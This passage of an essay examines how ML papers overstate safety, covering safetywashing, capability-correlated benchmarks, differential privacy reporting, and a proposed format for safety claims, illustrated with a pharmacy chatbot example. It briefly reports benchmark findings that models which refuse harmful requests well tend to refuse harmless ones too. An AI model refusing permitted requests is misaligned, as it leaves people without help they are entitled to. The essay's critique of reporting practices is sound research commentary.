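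Ren and colleagues define "safetywashing" as misrepresenting capability improvements as safety progress. Their correlations show that some benchmarks make this possible, but not that anyone has deceived others. They write that people can confuse the two "intentionally or not". They suggest public relations and competition for grants as possible causes, but didn't measure anyone's motives. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes their study as targeting "safety-claim inflation", although its main evidence is a set of benchmark scores, not a sample of claims.

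An improvement that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If a more capable chatbot gets more doses right, fewer customers come to harm. But the improvement isn't evidence that a safety method worked. Capability can also increase danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

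Later studies support the basic finding but complicate it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks with the same label, although some of these relationships were negative. For example, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models, but its accuracy score follows reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, because a model can answer wrongly by falling for a stereotype or by reasoning badly. But benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones did measure something distinct, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

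The choice of metric can also determine the result. R-Judge asks models to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that a model recognized as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) likewise reports that, across eight phone-operating agents, capability had a correlation of 0.91 with one safety measure and 0.24 with another.

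On some newer benchmarks, more capable models score little or no better on safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

### The case for short names

Defenders of names like Safe RLHF can reply that specialists read the definitions, and that a title has no room for a theorem's assumptions. Lipton and Steinhardt also acknowledge that high standards can slow research and may discourage unusual ideas. They cite a breakthrough paper on image recognition that didn't test which of its techniques were necessary. Several later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important that waiting for the tests might not have been worth it.

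A short name can be useful without being reassuring. "Average-cost RLHF" is only slightly longer than "Safe RLHF" and tells readers what the method limits. The claim that specialists read the definitions has less support. The clinicians in the 2014 trial had published clinical trials, run them or reviewed grant applications, but spin still affected their ratings. Specialists also repeated the claims about Soft-SPIBB and TRPO. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that clinicians and policymakers often rely on abstracts and conclusions because full articles take time to read and aren't always available.

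A stronger defense is that a misleading name does harm only if someone acts on it. The privacy survey supports this, since the descriptions changed what people believed but not whether they would share their data. An engineer who tests every chatbot thoroughly before release may lose nothing by misunderstanding the name of a training method. The name matters when it affects which method the engineer chooses or which tests the engineer considers unnecessary.

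### Choosing a "safe" method for a medical chatbot

Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy is choosing between two fine-tuning methods. Both papers promise "safe fine-tuning", with dangerous answers to at most 1% of questions. In tests, the rate was 0.5% for method A and 0.8% for method B, so the engineer chooses A.

The abstracts leave out that A limits the average over all questions, while B limits the rate for each age group separately. The chatbot gets 100,000 questions a month, 2,000 of them about children.

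| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers about adults | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Dangerous answers about children | 20% | 0.8% |
| Dangerous answers per month | 498 | 800 |
| Dangerous answers per month if pharmacists handle all questions about children | 98 | 784 |

Method A causes fewer dangerous answers in total, but the pharmacy won't release a chatbot that endangers more than 1% of the people in any age group, so the engineer should choose B. A test with 100 questions about children would reveal the problem, since A would give about 20 dangerous answers and B about one. But an engineer who believes that "safe" already covers every age group may not run this test.

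Other missing facts wouldn't change the choice. For example, A would be no safer for children if the limit had also held during training, or if A met it in 99.9% of training runs instead of 95%.

The way the pharmacy handles questions could still reverse the decision, because protection can also come from outside the model, as Kroll and colleagues point out. If pharmacists answer all questions about children, method A gives 98 dangerous answers a month and method B gives 784, so A becomes the better choice. But the pharmacy would have to recognize these questions reliably. To keep the rate for children within 1%, the chatbot could give at most 20 dangerous answers about children a month. With an error rate of 20%, it could answer no more than 100 of the 2,000 questions about children, so the pharmacy would have to redirect at least 95% of them.

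## Reporting conventions that would make the claims clear

The pharmacy's engineer would have avoided method A if she had also seen the rate of dangerous answers about children. Some research communities already have rules about which facts must accompany a claim. Machine-learning conferences use a general checklist, and researchers in differential privacy use a much more specific template. Neither is designed for training methods called safe, conservative, stable or aligned, but researchers could adapt parts of both.

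### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions about their paper, answering each with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a short justification. It rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Under the guidelines, these claims should include "important assumptions and limitations". Another question is whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof".

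These are good rules. Under a strict reading of the first, an abstract could not call Soft-SPIBB "provably-safe" without mentioning the method's assumption about uncertainty. The question about proofs is easier to satisfy than it looks. The TRPO paper could have earned a "Yes" because it states its theorem's assumptions and proves the theorem, even though its experiments used a different algorithm.

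*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents a method that makes image generators produce fewer unsafe pictures, and it includes a completed checklist. The researchers answered "Yes" to the question about claims and "N/A" to the one about proofs, because they prove no theorems. Both answers are reasonable, but someone who read only the checklist wouldn't learn that the main comparison tests only for nudity, or that a program decided which pictures were unsafe. The paper gives these facts elsewhere, but no question in the checklist specifically requires them.

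The same researchers answered "No" to the checklist items on providing code, the full instructions to the people who labeled pictures, and information about ethical review. The checklist therefore made some omissions easy to find. One paper can't show whether the checklist also changes what researchers write in their abstracts. Comparing papers from before and after a conference introduced the checklist would provide better evidence.

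### Guarantees for cars and drones

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) is a study of how researchers state guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as self-driving cars and drones. It covers 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and many safety guarantees held only if the system started in certain states. More than half of the labels for assumptions concerned the mathematical model of the system. Only 8.5% concerned sensors or perception, although a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them.

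The survey concludes that the level of probabilistic assurance is often unclear. For example, a paper might assume that the wind never exceeds a fixed speed and prove that a drone then never crashes. If the wind exceeds that speed on one flight in 100, the proof covers only 99% of flights, but the paper doesn't give that figure. As evidence, the survey reports that terms for probability and statistics made up only 14.1% of the elements needed to write the assumptions formally. This is weak evidence by itself, because a fixed limit is clear if the quantity can't physically exceed it. The survey doesn't count how many of the 321 guarantees were ambiguous.

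Li and colleagues recommend naming each source of randomness and giving it its own probability:

P_data(P_run(the guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over runs of the finished system, and the outer one is over the data used to build it. Suppose α is 1% and δ is 5%. If a company repeated the whole process of collecting data and building a drone, at least 95% of the resulting drones would fly safely on at least 99% of flights. The formula keeps these two percentages separate. For a method that limits an expected cost, the inner part becomes E[C] ≤ d.

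### Why "differentially private" needs more numbers

Differential privacy has the most developed reporting rules. It means that one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A claim of differential privacy is almost meaningless without the value of ε, because the maximum factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 485 million when ε = 20.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a consensus that an ε of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that the higher ones don't always protect people. The final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues, replaced the draft in March 2025. NIST says the guidelines should help organizations judge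 claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database.

The value of δ matters because it can permit a complete failure. If the pharmacy has 10,000 customers, an algorithm that publishes the full record of one random customer satisfies the definition with a δ just above 1 in 10,000. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) therefore recommends a δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, and gives 1/n^1.1 as an example. For the pharmacy, that is about 1 in 25,000, which would still permit an algorithm that publishes somebody's record 40% of the time. DP-SGD, the usual training algorithm, doesn't fail like this, but an unfamiliar algorithm might.

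A claim should also state the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. Suppose the pharmacy trains a chatbot on customers' questions with ε = 0.5. If the unit is a single question, including or leaving out one question changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65. But for a customer who asked 40 questions, the combined ε can be as high as 20.

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts, who agreed that organizations should disclose ε, δ and the unit but agreed less about which values are normal. Even specialists can misread an unclear unit. In one case, a confusing description led privacy researchers to think a guarantee was weaker than it was, and the original researchers had to clarify their description.

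Two claims can be hard to compare even when both include all three facts. The draft NIST guidelines show that a single guarantee can be written as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) adds that the strength of a guarantee depends on what "changing one record" means. For the same ε, a guarantee about replacing a record is roughly twice as strong as one about adding or removing a record.

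Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that reporting one pair of ε and δ can also make a good guarantee look useless. They consider an attacker who tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data and accepts a 10% rate of false alarms. For one image classifier, a full analysis proves that this attacker would detect a training record at most 61% of the time, while ε and δ alone show only that the rate is at most 99.95%. They propose instead reporting a single number, μ, which describes the whole trade-off between false alarms and detections almost exactly for algorithms like DP-SGD. With μ = 1, for example, the same attacker would detect a training record at most 39% of the time.

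### A template that people use

*How to DP-fy ML* contains the fullest template for machine learning. Researchers should report:

- whom people have to trust with the raw data
- which uses of the data the guarantee covers, such as the final training run but not the earlier search for good settings
- what the algorithm releases
- the unit of privacy and the definition of a changed record
- how they calculated the guarantee, which assumptions they made and whether those assumptions hold
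- the values of ε and δ
- the code, if possible.

The item about assumptions is the most useful for other fields. For example, researchers who shuffled their data but calculated ε for independent sampling have to disclose the mismatch. The template recommends that they also report a guarantee that doesn't rely on the false assumption.

*Mayfly* (2024), which describes a system for collecting statistics from people's devices, fills in the template in about 200 words. Its guarantee is ε = 2 per device per week. Because the unit is explicit, a reader can calculate that a device taking part every week for a year has a combined ε of up to 104, which guarantees practically nothing about the year as a whole. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) follows the same template. These papers show that researchers can use the template, but not how many do. *Practitioners' Perspectives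 on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposes a similar card for a public registry, so that people could look up the guarantees behind real products.

Good reporting hasn't ended misleading claims. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) warns that people may "privacy-wash" a model by saying that its training was differentially private. It notes that researchers usually train with an ε above 1, which lets them compare models but doesn't provide strong protection. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) repeats a similar warning that acceptable accuracy in machine learning typically requires an ε too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

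The reported ε can also be wrong. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that many papers calculate ε for an algorithm that adds up gradients and adds noise. But the training code then divides the result by the actual or expected batch size, which depends on the number of records. If one more record changes the divisor from 100 to 101, the noise shrinks by about 1%. An attacker who knows the other records couldn't detect this in one parameter, but could easily detect it across a million. In tests on small datasets, four implementations leaked more than the reported guarantee allowed. Tests this precise are impractical on large datasets, so the size of the gap there is less certain.

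Ordinary programming errors cause similar failures. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran privacy software on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, with the same random numbers each time, and checked whether the internal calculations differed by more than the code declared. They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. A template can't prevent such errors, but testers can try to disprove a claim if it is exact.

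### Safety cases for whole systems

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power support claims about a whole system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The pharmacy's safety case might argue that customers are unlikely to take a dangerous dose because the chatbot rarely recommends one, pharmacists answer at least 95% of the questions about children, and every box carries the right dose in large print. Each of these three claims would need its own evidence.

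A claim about a training method could support only the first part of this argument. It would be useful there if it specified the kinds of questions and the rate of dangerous answers. "We trained the chatbot with a safe method" would give the safety case's reviewers nothing to check.

### A claim in one sentence

The following convention for training methods is a proposal, not a published standard. Each claim would take one sentence:

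> [Method] keeps [quantity] within [a limit or a baseline] for [cases], with probability [p] over [source of randomness], [during training or afterwards], provided that [assumptions].

These parts answer the first six of the seven questions that a safety claim raises. The quantity needs an exact name because research on safe AI covers many problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 papers into eight kinds of risk, and the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data.

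A label then answers the seventh question, about evidence:

- **Proved for the algorithm run.** A theorem covers the code and the settings that produced the results. LoSBO's tests qualify, because the limits it used on noise and on the function's slope were correct.
- **Proved for an idealized version.** A theorem covers a related algorithm, as with TRPO and the privacy calculations that left out the division by batch size.
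- **Observed.** The evidence comes from experiments, as with PPO's clipping.

Each claim should have its own label, since one paper can contain all three kinds. Some theorems apply to the code only under an assumption that nobody can check, such as SafeOpt's bound on the norm of an unknown function. In that case, the assumption should be included in the claim and marked as unchecked.

Researchers should also calculate what a theorem guarantees at the settings they used, and print the worst possible outcome next to it. For SPIBB in the random mazes, the entry would read "permitted loss: 236; largest possible loss: 1". Readers could then see that the bound rules nothing out, even if they didn't understand the proof.

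Finally, with every average, papers should report the share of cases that break the limit and the result for the worst group. The worst group's result can be misleading when each group has few tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions in each of 20 groups, and testers ask 100 questions per group. There is a 31% chance that at least one group gets four or more dangerous answers, which would put its measured rate at four or more times the true rate. Papers should therefore also report the number of tests and a confidence interval for each group.

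The table separates the published recommendations from what the proposal adds.

| Part of the claim | Published recommendation | Addition for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and cases | State what counts as one record and which uses of data the guarantee covers (*How to DP-fy ML*) | Name the cost model or judge, and the prompts or states |
| Probability | Separate the randomness in the data from the randomness in use (Li and colleagues) | Say so if the method limits only an average |
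| Assumptions | State whether they hold (*How to DP-fy ML*) | Change the evidence label if one fails |
| Evidence | Give complete assumptions and proofs (NeurIPS) | Say whether the proof covers the algorithm run |
| Numbers | Report ε and δ (*How to DP-fy ML*) | Give the bound at the settings used, the worst possible outcome, the violation rate and the worst group |

### Three claims rewritten

**An expected-cost method.** A paper might say that Safe RLHF produces a safe language model. Using the results that Peng and colleagues measured for Llama3.2-3B, the claim becomes:

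> After training with Safe RLHF, the model's responses to the test prompts had an average cost-model score of −6.92. The limit was 0, and the average after basic fine-tuning alone was 7.51. This is an observed result. The model exceeded the limit in 23% of its responses. The worst category of harm was [category], at a rate of [rate].

The average needs no further assumption, but it measures real harm only if the cost model scores harm correctly. To fill the last blank, the researchers would have to report separate results for each category, because these can't be calculated from the overall figures.

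**A lower-bound value estimate.** The loose claim is that CQL's value estimates are guaranteed to be pessimistic. The version with the second penalty supports this instead:

> For a fixed policy, CQL's converged estimate of the policy's value is at or below the true value in every recorded state, with probability at least 1 − δ over the records. This holds if the records include every action in each of those states and the penalty weight is above the theorem's threshold. The evidence is a proof for an idealized version that stores a separate estimate for each state and action.

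The claim is about the policy's value, so it doesn't imply that the estimate for each action is low. The experiments with deep networks need a separate entry, labeled "observed", giving the average amounts, from 7.5 to 43.2, by which the estimates fell below the actual returns. The theorem gives no numerical guarantee for those experiments, because their penalty weights didn't come from its threshold. The violation rate would be the share of states in which the estimate was too high.

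**A "stable" optimizer.** Instead of saying that Soft Musec makes training stable, a paper could write:

> At the highest learning rate tested, training converged with Soft Musec on models with 491 million, 613 million and 1.63 billion parameters, but with Muon it converged on none of them. This is an observed result. The runs were [steps] steps long, and [number] of [number] failed.

The number of runs matters because, if there was one run per model size, three successes can't rule out a failure rate of 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The settings should include the largest step each optimizer can take, since equal learning rates don't guarantee equal steps. The convergence theorem would be a separate claim labeled "proved for an idealized version", because it doesn't cover Soft Musec's approximate clipping.

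### Objections

The rewritten claim about CQL takes more than 70 words, and few authors would give it that much space in an abstract. NeurIPS avoids this problem for its checklist by not counting it toward the page limit, and *Mayfly* puts its privacy statement in an appendix. But not everyone will read an appendix. None of the 17 analysts who tested privacy software opened the research papers it linked to. A sensible compromise is to put the quantity, the cases and the evidence label in the abstract and in the software's documentation, and the rest in an appendix. For CQL, the short version could be "a lower bound on the policy's average value, proved for an idealized version".

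Authors may also treat the form as a formality. This can happen with the NeurIPS checklist because it is easy to answer "Yes", and a conference can automatically check only that the checklist is included. A violation rate takes more work to produce, and readers can check it by running the model. The evidence label is easier to get wrong or exaggerate. To check it, reviewers would have to compare the proof with the code, as Fiedler and colleagues did for SafeOpt, and many won't have time. Requiring authors to list every difference between the two would make this comparison easier. The TRPO paper's list of departures from its theory is a good example.

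Gaming is harder to prevent. In the pharmacy example, method A gives dangerous answers to 20% of 2,000 questions about children. If the researchers combine these with 20,000 questions about young adults, of which 0.1% get dangerous answers, the rate for the combined group is 1.9%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Researchers can also raise a limit after seeing the results, or pick the judge that gives the lowest rate. They should choose the groups, limits and judges before testing, and publish the counts for each group so that others can regroup them. Someone could still choose convenient groups in advance, but readers would be able to see the choice.

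The most serious objection is that exact numbers can be misleading when another model measures the harm. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, for example, four programs and a group of five PhD students rated the same pictures. The students didn't know which method had produced which picture. The table gives the share of pictures rated unsafe for an earlier method and the new one, both built on the same safeguard.

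| Judge | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma2 | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| People | 47.9% | 13.1% |

A paper that used only Llama Guard 4 would have reported about half the rate that people found. But the new method did much better than the earlier one according to every judge, so the claim of improvement is far more reliable than any single percentage. Researchers should report the range across judges and have people check a sample.

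A judge's errors distort the measured rate even more when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and an automatic judge misses a fifth of them but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. A chatbot that never gave a dangerous answer would still score 2%. A paper should therefore report the judge's error rates next to the violation rate. If the errors are larger than the limit, as they are here for a limit of 1%, the researchers need a better judge before they can say whether the chatbot meets it.
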